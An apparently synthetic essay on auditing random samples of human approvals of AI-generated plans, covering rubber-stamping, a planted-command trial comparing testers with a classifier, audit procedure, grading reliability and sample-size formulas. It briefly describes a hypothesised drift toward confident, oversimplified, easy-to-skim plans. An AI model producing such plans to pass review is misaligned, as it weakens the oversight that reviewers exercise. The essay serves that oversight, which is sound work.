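# Auditing a random sample of approvals to check that reviewers understood the AI plans they approved

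## What a comprehension audit checks, and why only some approvals are audited

A comprehension audit checks whether a person who approved a piece of work understood it at the time. The work is typically something an AI system produced, such as a plan to change a company's software or run an experiment, that a person must accept before anything happens. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) proposed audits under this name in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. In these audits, people explain their work to auditors without help from AI. The researchers had in mind the laboratories that build the most capable AI systems, where whole teams are responsible for large pieces of research. They acknowledge a lack of real-world experience with the method.

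The same idea applies to a smaller and more common case, in which one reviewer approves or rejects one plan. An auditor later questions the reviewer about an approved plan, usually face to face, in enough depth to tell whether the reviewer understood it or is bluffing. Such an audit can take longer than the review did, so the proposal is to audit only a random sample of approvals, much as financial auditors examine a selection of a company's transactions.

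### What an approval leaves behind

Someone gives an AI system a task, the system writes a plan and stops, and a reviewer accepts or rejects the plan. If the reviewer accepts it, the system carries it out. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend a similar design, in which the model can only propose actions and the power to authorise them is kept outside it. They would let low-risk actions go ahead automatically, require explicit human confirmation at medium risk, and require an independent check for the most dangerous actions. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, long worked in a similar way by default, asking the user for approval before running commands or changing files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

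Human review of AI plans relies on the reviewer's approval, but the record of an approval contains very little. For each permission decision, the usage logs that Anthropic documents for Claude Code hold a timestamp, the name of the tool, the word "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision (such as a stored setting or the user). They have no field for whether the reviewer read the plan. Two reviewers who accept the same plan in the same minute would leave matching entries, even if one traced every step and looked up what each step deletes while the other saw only the title.

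Anthropic also lets an organisation's administrators record how long a request waited for the user's decision. But a forty-minute wait could mean that the reviewer was studying the request or was away from their desk.

A high approval rate is ambiguous evidence of rubber-stamping, which means approving a plan without examining it enough to understand it. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that when people approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be ceremonial. They use "fictional human oversight" to describe arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval that looks like growing trust may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

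Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran into this ambiguity in *Habituation at the Gate*, which followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) from AI coding agents. The data covered 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviewing experience to the last. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think this increase more likely came from requests sitting longer in a queue, and then getting a shorter look, than from reviewers taking more care.

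They consider three explanations: reviewers had learned that the agents deserved trust, a growing backlog pushed reviewers towards approval, or reviewers had slipped into habit. They lean towards habit, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This pattern is suggestive, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved over the period, and if it did, commenting less would be sensible. Logs of approvals and comments can't settle the matter, because nobody asked the reviewers what they had understood.

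Being unable to tell careful approvals from hasty ones may also make later plans worse. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat user approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. A tired reviewer's hasty approval then counts as much as a careful one, and the system may drift towards confident, oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed it.

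### Three questions about one approval

A comprehension audit checks whether a reviewer understood a particular plan when approving it. It does not check whether the plan was good or whether the reviewer is competent at that kind of work, though people easily confuse these questions.

Suppose an AI plans to move customer records into a new database, and one step deletes the old copy before anybody has checked the new one. A database engineer with twenty years' experience skims the plan and approves it. The engineer is competent but did not understand the plan, so this is a comprehension failure, meaning an approval whose reviewer did not understand the important parts of the plan at the time. It would still be a comprehension failure if the steps had been in the right order and no records had been lost, because the same skim would have let the bad version through.

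General competence is no substitute for an audit, because an examination or a licence can show that someone is able to understand plans of a certain kind, but not whether they made the effort to understand a particular one. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experts also over-rely on AI, and that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will then do.

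The distinction also works in the reviewer's favour. A reviewer who noticed the early deletion, accepted it because a backup existed, and was wrong about the backup has made an error of judgment, which Bodkin and colleagues don't count as a comprehension failure by itself. In their fictional example, an engineer gets a strange result on one benchmark, reruns the test with a new random seed on a different machine, gets normal numbers and ships the report without finding the cause. He passes because he knew about the anomaly, could list plausible causes and could say what he had left unresolved. Bodkin and colleagues want the audit to measure only lost understanding, and they think people will hide fewer problems if admitting one does not fail them.

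The principle is sensible, though the example is more borderline than they allow. The engineer wrongly believed that the second run limited how much the anomaly could matter. One could call that poor scientific judgment, as they do, or a failure to understand what his own test had established. Auditors will meet many such cases, and two auditors may well disagree about the same one.

A reviewer can fail a comprehension audit because the approval screen showed too little to understand the plan, not because they were lazy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of AI agents that work on users' files, links 31 of the 290 reports it covers to prompts that displayed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026)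 compares several designs for approval screens. Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from simply showing reviewers the relevant evidence. Using that evidence to state the action's consequence was associated with better comprehension and faster decisions, although the uncertainty was wide. So if several good reviewers fail on the same kind of plan, the screen is a plausible cause.

### How closely people look before they approve

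No one has published the share of approved AI plans that reviewers failed to understand. The most striking related evidence comes from Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In auto mode, an automated classifier screens the assistant's actions in the user's place. Anthropic wanted to show that this was at least as safe as asking people, so it published numbers on how people respond when asked.

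Users approved 97% of permission prompts, the requests to run a single command or make a single change. (An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%.) When the assistant presented a whole plan, however, they rejected it 39% of the time. The high approval rate for prompts is less worrying than it seems, since Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which users should approve. The rejection rate for plans is mildly encouraging for safety processes that depend on people approving plans, because it suggests that users don't approve everything. But a person can reject a plan merely because it isn't what they wanted, and the rejection rate doesn't measure how well people understood the 61% of plans they didn't reject.

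Anthropic also ran a trial, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

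The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

These numbers are bad for human review, and they come from a company arguing for its own product. That does not make them wrong, but it is a reason to want someone else to repeat the trial. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and a person guarding their own company's database might check more carefully. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures that show a decline over a session come from different people. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor timed the switch. If it was timed by the clock, people who clicked quickly would have gone through more prompts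 before the planted command appeared, and part of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

The trial's most important limit here is that it measured whether testers caught a bad command, not whether they understood a plan. A tester who refused everything would have scored 100% without understanding anything, and a reviewer can understand what a twenty-step plan is for, how it works and where it could go wrong, yet still miss one bad line. Users also treated plans and single prompts so differently that it would be a mistake to apply the 13.6% to plan approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people review the assistant's actions themselves when these involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on, and an audit would be most useful for those approvals.

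Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before their methods could detect any use of AI coding agents, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Among changes with no detected AI use, the share that got at least one human review was 77 to 78% in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. Among changes with detected AI use, it was 71% in June 2026. A manager who tracked only whether reviews took place would have seen little to worry about.

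The fall in review comments is evidence against that reassuring view. In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines of changed code. By June 2026, they left 1.44 on changes with detected AI use (36% of the early-2024 rate) and 1.82 on the rest (46%). The second group surely includes some AI-written code too, since many tools leave no trace that the researchers could find.

Loss of attention may explain less of this than the headline percentages suggest, because the changes themselves grew. Based on the study's monthly totals, the average reviewed change went from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 lines in June 2026 without detected AI use and 770 with it. Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments per change in both groups, down from roughly 1.4 to 1.1, even though they had more code to review. Whether that counts as neglect depends on what the extra lines were.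 The count includes generated files and copied-in libraries, which few people would read closely.

Even a perfect count of comments would be only a proxy for attention, which is necessary for understanding but does not guarantee it. A reviewer may read every line of a clean change and have nothing to add, or may ask an AI assistant questions that are not recorded as comments. Another may leave three comments about variable names and miss the point of the change. Bodkin and colleagues treat these metrics as hints about where an auditor might look, and warn that steady numbers do not show that comprehension is good, and changed numbers do not prove that it is bad.

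### Why a sample

If logs cannot show whether reviewers understood a plan, someone has to ask them. Some ways of asking are quick enough to use with everyone. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest a field in which reviewers justify each decision in their own words, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest short questions at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption an approval rests on. Either may well make reviewers think, but both are weak tests because a reviewer who hasn't read the plan can have an AI assistant write the answers. A stronger test needs an auditor who knows the plan, asks about it and follows up on the answers, which takes much more time.

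Suppose ten reviewers each approve 200 plans a quarter and spend 30 minutes on each plan. Reviewing all 2,000 plans takes 1,000 hours. If one deep audit takes 3 person-hours, auditing every approval would take 6,000 hours, six times as long as the reviewing. At about 500 working hours per employee per quarter, the company would need twelve full-time auditors to check work that two full-time reviewers could do. It would do better to use that time to have several people review each plan in the first place.

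Auditing only a sample of approvals reduces the work in proportion. In the example, each percentage point on the audit rate (the share of approvals that receive a deep audit) adds 20 audits and 60 hours. But most approvals then go unaudited. At an audit rate of 2%, 98 of every 100 approved plans go ahead on the reviewer's word alone, and auditing the other two does not catch a bad plan among the 98. To be worthwhile, sampling must therefore have benefits beyond catching bad plans in the sample.

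A comprehension audit can estimate the failure rate, the share of all approvals that are comprehension failures, but only if the approvals are chosen at random. An auditor who picks the ones that look suspicious will probably find more failures but won't know how common failure is among the rest. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want at least some audits to use a random or stratified sample (one spread across the organisation's units), so that trends over time are meaningful.

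Auditors can also use a sample to find reviewers who fail, so that the organisation can retrain them, reduce their workload or fix the screens they use. For this purpose, it helps to pick approvals that look suspicious, and an auditor might reasonably start with a reviewer who approved thirty plans in one afternoon.

Random audits may also deter careless reviewing. A reviewer who knows that any approval could lead to an hour of questions has a reason to read every plan properly, including the many that will never be audited. Bodkin and colleagues expect this as a secondary benefit, based on a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more checking. Deterrence would require no work beyond the audits themselves and would apply to all 2,000 approvals, so it matters a great deal whether it works.

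These purposes have to share the same limited hours. In the example, a 2% audit rate gives 40 audits a quarter, drawn at random. That is enough for a rough idea of the whole group's failure rate, but with ten reviewers it is only about four audits each, which is little evidence about any one person.

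## How to conduct and grade one deep audit

Bodkin and colleagues give a step-by-step procedure for deep audits, but they designed it for research teams, so some of it has to change for a single reviewer. A team passes if at least one member can explain each important part of the work. A reviewer approves a plan alone, so nobody else can answer for them. If they relied on a colleague's advice about one step, they should be able to say what they asked and why the answer satisfied them.

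The auditor should also expect less of a reviewer than of an author. A research team may have spent months on its project, while the reviewers in the running example spend 30 minutes on a plan that an AI system wrote. A fair standard is what a careful reviewer could have learned in that time from the available material. A company could measure this by having a colleague study the same plan for 30 minutes and then answer the auditor's questions.

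### Preparation and notice

Before the reviewer knows about the audit, the auditor learns what each step of the plan would do, decides which steps matter most, and looks for records of what the reviewer considered. The auditor needs the exact version that the reviewer approved, because a later version may differ in the step under discussion. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a similar precaution in a university course where an AI system examined 247 students on their own programs. The students could not change their files after the deadline.

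Where possible, the auditor should not know how the plan turned out. The faulty step looks obvious once a plan has gone wrong, so an auditor who knows the outcome may wrongly conclude that the reviewer didn't understand the plan.

Bodkin and colleagues let auditors use AI to find and learn material, provided that they can run the meeting and defend their grades from their own understanding. Without this condition, a reviewer could fail for contradicting an auditor who had relied on a mistaken AI summary. Outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after a security incident in July 2026 had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

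During preparation, auditors may decide that a piece of work doesn't need a meeting, because the risk is low or the records already show good understanding. They then end the audit with a short "screening report". Bodkin and colleagues rightly don't allow this for work chosen at random, because dropping the approvals that looked fine would bias the sample.

The auditor announces the audit only after preparing for it. Bodkin and colleagues want the meeting to follow soon enough that people can't make up for missing understanding, but they don't give a number of days. For a large research project, a few days' notice may be safe, because nobody can learn months of work in that time. But if a plan takes 30 minutes to review, a reviewer with one free afternoon could do the whole review after the announcement and arrive well prepared.

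One solution is to keep a regular hour free in each reviewer's week and use it only when there is an audit. The reviewer would learn at the start of the meeting which plan is being audited. If the meeting doesn't take place within the allowed time, Bodkin and colleagues suggest recording the result as "unable to assess" and putting the work on hold until the meeting happens, so that nobody benefits from postponing it.

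### The meeting

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a maximum of about ninety minutes, but an audit of one plan should usually be shorter. In the running example, an hour with one auditor and one reviewer uses two of the three person-hours, leaving one for preparation and the report.

The reviewer may use software, including an AI assistant, to find and display parts of the plan, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must say when an answer relies on something they learned after approving. The auditor starts with open questions, repeats each answer back to check for misunderstandings, and asks follow-up questions. The tone should match a blameless review after an accident, and the result should not count against the reviewer in a performance appraisal.

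An auditor can easily ask questions that the plan's summary answers. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes ten-minute oral examinations on AI-assisted code and warns that students can simply read the code's fluent comments aloud. One of its standard questions is "What did the AI decide that you didn't?" This question also works well for plans, because a task description leaves many choices open and a reviewer who read the plan carefully should have noticed how the AI settled some of them.

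Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), in *greCAPTCHA*, tested four kinds of question on researchers, and all four would suit the plan from the previous section to move customer records to a new database. The auditor could ask:

- which of several versions of a detail matches the plan, such as the point at which the old copy disappears
- why a choice that the plan doesn't explain is reasonable, such as moving the records in batches
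- what a concept that the plan takes for granted means, such as a database lock
- under what realistic conditions the plan would go wrong, and how

Researchers who took the test thought deep questions about minor details gave better evidence of understanding than questions about a paper's overall purpose, which someone can guess from the title.

### Why follow-up questions matter

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate their method with two invented audits, Case A and Case B, which they generated with Anthropic's model Claude Fable and then edited. In Case A, a five-person team has built a program that tries many ways of fine-tuning a model, gives each run a combined score, and automatically sends the best model to a queue that other teams use. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code.

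The team's lead describes the program well and gives a sensible reason for using one combined score instead of several separate requirements. The auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the lead replies that the program would leave it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where, another team member opens the code and finds that the program instead fills in the missing measurements with the median from the completed runs. A run that broke down could therefore score higher than completed runs on tests it never took. The auditor asks whether this has happened, and the lead doesn't know.

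The team passes on design but fails on implementation, and so fails the audit, because the fault affects which models reach other teams. The lead's wrong answer was a reasonable guess about how such a program ought to work. An experienced person can often describe a typical plan without having read the actual one, and an auditor who accepted the first plausible answer would have passed this team.

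The same thing could happen with the database plan. If an auditor asks when the old copy disappears, a reviewer who skimmed the plan might say "after the check", because any sensible plan would do it in that order. Asking which step performs the check would show that the reviewer was guessing.

Case B is the audit from the previous section in which an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis of a strange benchmark result. During the meeting he discovers that he never entered the problem in the bug tracker, and the auditors recommend more rigorous analysis and better tracking of open problems. But he knew what he had left unresolved, while the lead in Case A was wrong about what his own program did. Both cases are fictional, so they illustrate how the grading is supposed to work but don't show that real auditors would grade this way.

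### Grading by topic

Bodkin and colleagues ask for one of three depths of understanding, depending on the topic. They don't expect anyone to explain why a deep learning model behaves as it does when researchers in the field can't. The table shows their scheme and one way to adapt it to a reviewer's approval.

| Depth required | Topics in a team's research | Possible topics for one approved plan |
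|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design; how the software behaves; the process followed | What the important steps do and in what order; what nobody can undo; what the reviewer checked before approving |
| Familiarity | Key findings; analysis of results | The evidence the plan relies on, such as earlier test results |
| Limited | Model internals; root causes of model behaviour | Why the AI system proposed this plan and not another |

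The auditor grades each topic separately, then gives one of three overall grades. A pass means the reviewer had an acceptable understanding of everything examined, possibly with small gaps. A conditional pass means the reviewer didn't adequately understand something that isn't critical and must correct this by a deadline. A failure means the reviewer showed a significant lack of understanding of something important, or gave generally weak answers.

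Good answers on one topic don't make up for a critical gap in another, as Case A shows. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* similarly scores students on five topics but fails any student who can't show adequate checking of the work, whatever their total. This seems right for reviewers too, since checking is what an organisation wants from them.

A reviewer should get a conditional pass only for gaps in less important parts of the plan. In their detailed grading rules, Bodkin and colleagues use the conditional pass largely for knowledge that a team lost when a colleague left, but that cannot excuse a reviewer who approved the plan personally.

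Afterwards, the auditor writes a report that grades the reviewer's understanding by topic and supports each claim about it with evidence from the meeting or the records. The reviewer sees a draft and can ask for corrections. A reviewer who still disagrees can appeal to a review board, which can assign other auditors to repeat the audit. Bodkin and colleagues strongly prefer relying on the original meeting, though, because a second one gives people more time to prepare.

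The exam results in *Explain Your Code* give another reason to avoid second meetings. Students could retake an exam, typically after a disappointing grade, and their scores rose by a median of 11 points between the first and last attempt. Some may have learned more in between, but Sarne and colleagues point out that low scores are partly bad luck, so a second attempt tends to go better even if the student understands no more than before. If only failed reviewers got a second audit, some would pass for this reason alone.

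### When to hold the audit

Right after an approval, the reviewer still remembers the plan, but an audit then interrupts other work and leaves the auditor no time to prepare. In a late audit, it is hard to tell whether the reviewer forgot the plan or never understood it. In the running example, each reviewer approves about 15 plans a week, so six weeks after approving a plan, they will have approved about 90 others and may be unable to explain it even if they understood it at the time.

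Letting the reviewer see the plan during the meeting helps with forgetting, but they may then be understanding it for the first time. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an experiment on how programmers understand code, addressed the same problem with a time limit. Participants could still see the code while answering four multiple-choice questions about it, but they had only two to three minutes, too little to put off their reading until the quiz. An auditor could likewise show the relevant step and expect a fairly prompt answer. Speed is only a rough guide, because anxiety, a disability or working in a second language can slow someone down, and Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to make allowances for them.

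Expertise makes the problem worse, because the database engineer with twenty years' experience who skimmed the plan could probably work out good answers during the meeting. Payan and colleagues test whether people have the knowledge to check a piece of work, and they say that having this knowledge does not show that anyone did the checking.

The best remedy is evidence from the time of the approval. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, recommends that scientists keep a short record of the choices that AI shaped while they work, so that others can check them later. A reviewer could similarly write two or three sentences on what they checked, what worried them and why they approved anyway. Such a note proves little by itself, but it gives the auditor something to ask about. If the note says that deleting the old copy is safe because of the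 nightly backup, the auditor can ask how the reviewer knew that the backup was working, since a reviewer who checked will usually remember where they looked.

Bodkin and colleagues also treat missing documentation as evidence against a team, but only where documentation would be expected. A company that has never asked its reviewers for notes shouldn't hold missing notes against them.

It seems sensible to audit an approval within two or three working days, which would require the company to draw approvals for audit continuously, not at the end of the quarter. If the auditor still can't tell whether the reviewer forgot the plan or never understood it, it would be better to record the audit as inconclusive than to guess. Bodkin and colleagues reserve "unable to assess" for meetings that never took place, but the category would be useful here too.

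### Who should audit

An auditor must understand the plan at least as well as a careful reviewer would. Bodkin and colleagues ask for auditors with a subject expert's qualifications and training in the organisation's systems. Their proposed pilot allows about two weeks for this training. Nobody who had a meaningful role in the work, or supervised it, may audit it. Auditors should rotate so the same person doesn't always examine the same team.

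They would prefer external auditors with long-term access to the company. They build on *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI companies and defines four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors spend months inside the company and have authority to interview staff.

External auditors may still depend on the company for money or continued access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its models and safety measures. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI could in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they spoke to. Those assessments don't test what reviewers understand, but a comprehension audit on the same terms would be close to worthless, since the company could offer its best-prepared people. Randomly selecting an approval also selects its reviewer, and no manager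 should be able to substitute someone else.

Outside auditors may be unrealistic for a company with ten reviewers. It could instead use a senior engineer from another department who answers to neither the reviewer nor the reviewer's manager, ideally with someone outside the company regrading a few of the recordings. This is better than having reviewers audit each other. They know the work, but each would soon be questioned by someone they had just graded, which gives them a strong incentive to be lenient. The reviewer's manager is also a poor choice, because the manager may want approvals to keep moving and will later write the reviewer's appraisal.

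### How often the grade is wrong

An auditor may pass a reviewer who didn't understand the plan, because the reviewer bluffed well or was never asked about the part they had missed. An auditor may also fail a reviewer who did understand it but was nervous, had since forgotten, or gave a correct answer that the auditor didn't expect. Some of the researchers whom Payan and colleagues tested complained that the automated grader rejected correct but unexpected answers, and a few began to doubt their own expertise when it marked their answers wrong.

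A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to their understanding. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, had 86 programmers judge AI-written statements about what a piece of code does. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct statements but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both. The length of an answer may also mislead. In *Explain Your Code*, students who wrote more got higher scores, either because they knew more or because the AI grader was biased toward long answers.

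No pilot of comprehension audits seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the best evidence comes from other oral examinations, which medical educators have studied for decades. Examiners may give too much weight to their first or last impression, let one good quality influence how they judge everything else, or be swayed by liking the candidate, according to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*. Fixed questions and grading rules usually help. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, a systematic review, reports that agreement between examiners rose from 0.49 to 0.82 after standardisation or training, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

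But a structured examination does not guarantee that examiners will mark consistently. In *Enhancing medical assessment strategies*, four examiners, working in two pairs, marked 151 students between them. In the structured examination, the first examiners in the two pairs gave an average mark of 6.26, and the second examiners gave 5.78. The overall difference in the traditional examination was smaller and could have been due to chance.

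Bodkin and colleagues propose to measure agreement in a pilot of at least 22 audits, with two auditors who grade separately before comparing notes. Their target is at least 90% agreement on the topic grades. How strict this is depends on how many topics pass. Suppose both auditors pass 90% of topics. If they assigned those passes at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, 90% agreement would then score (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. That is slightly below the range of 0.47 to 0.82 in the systematic review. If half the topics failed, the same 90% would score 0.80. A pilot should therefore also report the chance-adjusted figure, and include enough poor performances to make it meaningful. In *Assessment consistency in special care dentistry*, examiners graded only two standardised performances,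 too few for the paper's statistic to show much about whether they agreed.

Two auditors at the same meeting also hear the same answers. If neither had asked about the run that stopped early in Case A, they would have agreed on the wrong grade. The students' examinations show that grading can be consistent on one set of answers even when scores vary widely between examinations. When the AI grader marked the same transcripts again, its scores had a correlation of 0.978 between repeats. But when the same students sat two examinations, their scores correlated at only 0.313. Sarne and colleagues cite a similar correlation of 0.34 from a course with human examiners.

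That doesn't prove that a single examination is unreliable, because the two examinations covered different programs, about three weeks apart, and a student may well have understood one program better than the other. Nobody examined the same student twice on the same program under comparable conditions, which would be the relevant test for an audit.

A grader can give consistent scores and still be wrong. A separate AI system in the same course graded the quality of the students' code, and its repeated scores agreed almost perfectly (0.999). Yet in 148 of 216 reviews of one exercise, it deducted points for a fault in a file that the teachers had supplied. Students appealed five of the oral grades, and the teaching staff upheld all five appeals. These appeals were self-selected, so they can't establish an error rate, and the staff never compared the other grades with a human examiner's.

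To find out how often grades are right, auditors need cases where they already know what the reviewer understood. Payan and colleagues created such cases by questioning 31 researchers about one of their own papers and an unfamiliar one they had been given the day before. A randomly chosen own-paper test has about a 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper test. This is encouraging, but an author and a newcomer probably differ more in understanding than a careful reviewer and one who skimmed.

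For a closer test, a company could give some colleagues 30 minutes to study a plan and others three minutes to skim it, then have auditors examine them all without knowing who had studied and who had skimmed. A short written quiz before the audit would identify any skimmers who had understood the plan anyway. The audit's sensitivity is the share of poorly understood plans that auditors fail, and its specificity is the share of well understood plans that they pass.

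Suppose auditors fail 16 of 20 people who hadn't understood the plan and pass 18 of 20 who had. Their sensitivity is 80% and their specificity 90%, though with so few cases the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. If 5% of approvals are comprehension failures, 40 random audits will include about two. The auditors would catch one or two, but would also wrongly fail about four reviewers who had understood their plans. With failures this rare, roughly seven in ten failing grades would be mistakes, so a second auditor should check the recording of every failed audit before the company acts on it.

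## How many approvals to audit

A company may audit a sample of approvals to detect comprehension failures if they are common, or to find an upper bound on the failure rate. One short formula gives the number of audits needed for either purpose. It assumes that auditors grade every audit correctly, so a company whose auditors make mistakes needs more audits.

### The chance of finding at least one failure

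Suppose reviewers failed to understand a share p of the approvals, and an auditor draws one approval at random. The chance that its reviewer understood it is 1 − p. If the auditor draws n approvals, the chance that the reviewers understood all of them is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The detection probability, the chance that the sample contains at least one failure, is the remainder:

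detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 5%, the detection probability with three audits is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 14%. With forty audits, which is a 2% audit rate in the running example, it is 87%.

To find how many audits give a detection probability D, one solves the formula for n, using natural logarithms, and rounds up:

n = ln(1 − D) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The company needs 59 audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure when the failure rate is 5%. The calculation is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95), or −2.996 ÷ −0.0513, which gives 58.4 and is rounded up.

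Bodkin and colleagues published the results for failure rates of 5%, 10% and 25% and detection probabilities of 50%, 90% and 99%. The same formula gives the 1% row and the 95% column in this table.

| Failure rate | 50% detection | 90% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |

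The number of audits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, so a failure rate one-fifth as high takes five times as many audits. Raising the chance from 90% to 99% doubles the number of audits.

Bodkin and colleagues mainly want to catch a systematic loss of understanding, in which failures would be common. Seventeen audits a quarter are plenty for that, since they have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of the work would fail. If only 5% would fail, that chance drops to 58%. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend relying more on warning signs when failures are rare.

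Their table assumes that auditors choose approvals at random, without using warning signs, and that failures are independent, so one doesn't make another more likely. It also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they examine.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of approvals in the quarter, so a company with 200,000 approvals would need the same 59 audits as one with 2,000. It very slightly overestimates the number of audits needed because it treats each draw as if the auditor had put the previous approval back. Auditors set each approval aside, so every understood approval they draw makes the next draw a little more likely to find a failure.

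Correcting for this in the running example reduces the number of audits from 59 to 58 for a failure rate of 5%, and from 299 to 277 for 1%. The US federal government's audit office says in its *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO, 2026) that the correction is generally small unless the sample exceeds 10% of the population. Here 299 audits would be 15%. But even 277 audits would take 831 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for the reviewing itself. A company of this size can realistically look for a failure rate of 5%, but hardly for one of 1%.

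### Which failure rate to look for

Choosing p requires judgment, because no formula determines it. Financial auditors make a similar choice when they test whether a client's staff followed a control, such as a rule that a manager must approve every invoice. They first set a tolerable rate, the highest rate of lapses they would accept without changing their opinion of the control. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, suggests that 5% or less might be reasonable when the auditor relies on the sample alone, and 10% or more when the auditor also relies on other tests.

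With a tolerable rate of 5% and a confidence level of 90%, GAO uses a sample of 45 items with no lapses allowed. Bodkin and colleagues give the same number for a 90% chance of detection at a 5% failure rate, because the calculation is the same. GAO accepts 90% because its auditors generally learn more about a control from other tests, inquiries and observation. A company auditing comprehension has good reason to require 95%, because its logs don't show whether reviewers understood the plans and it has little other evidence.

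The number of approvals to audit should also depend on how much harm results when a reviewer approves a plan without understanding it. The PCAOB points out that a lapse in a control doesn't necessarily make the accounts wrong, because a payment that nobody approved may still be proper. Most plans that reviewers approve without understanding will likewise be fine.

Suppose 2% of the plans that reviewers approve without understanding contain a serious fault that a careful reviewer would have caught. At a failure rate of 5%, reviewers in the running example approve 100 plans a quarter without understanding them, and two of these are seriously faulty. At a failure rate of 1%, there would be one such faulty plan every two or three quarters. Some companies could tolerate either figure, while others would find two a quarter intolerable. The 2% is a guess and could easily be too low, because long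 and complicated plans probably contain more faults than short ones, and reviewers may also be more inclined to skim them.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the company audits 59 approvals and every reviewer passes. The best single estimate of the overall failure rate is the rate in the sample, which is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If it were 5%, a sample of 59 would still contain no failures 4.8% of the time. At higher rates, a sample with no failures would be less likely.

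The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. This means that if the true rate were 5% or more, a sample with no failures would occur at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 5%, because that chance also depends on what there was reason to believe beforehand. For example, someone who had watched the reviewers approve thirty plans in an afternoon might reasonably still suspect a higher rate.

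*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact 95% confidence ceiling on the adverse event rate, p, when a trial of n patients produces no adverse events. The ceiling is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. When n is above about 30, the ceiling is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For 59 audits with no failures, the exact formula gives 4.95% and the shortcut gives 5.1%. For 40 audits, they give 7.2% and 7.5%.

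In the running example, a clean sample of 59 sets a ceiling of 5% on the failure rate, but that still allows for almost 100 approvals that the reviewer didn't understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits. Even if all 22 came out clean, the failure rate could be as high as 13%.

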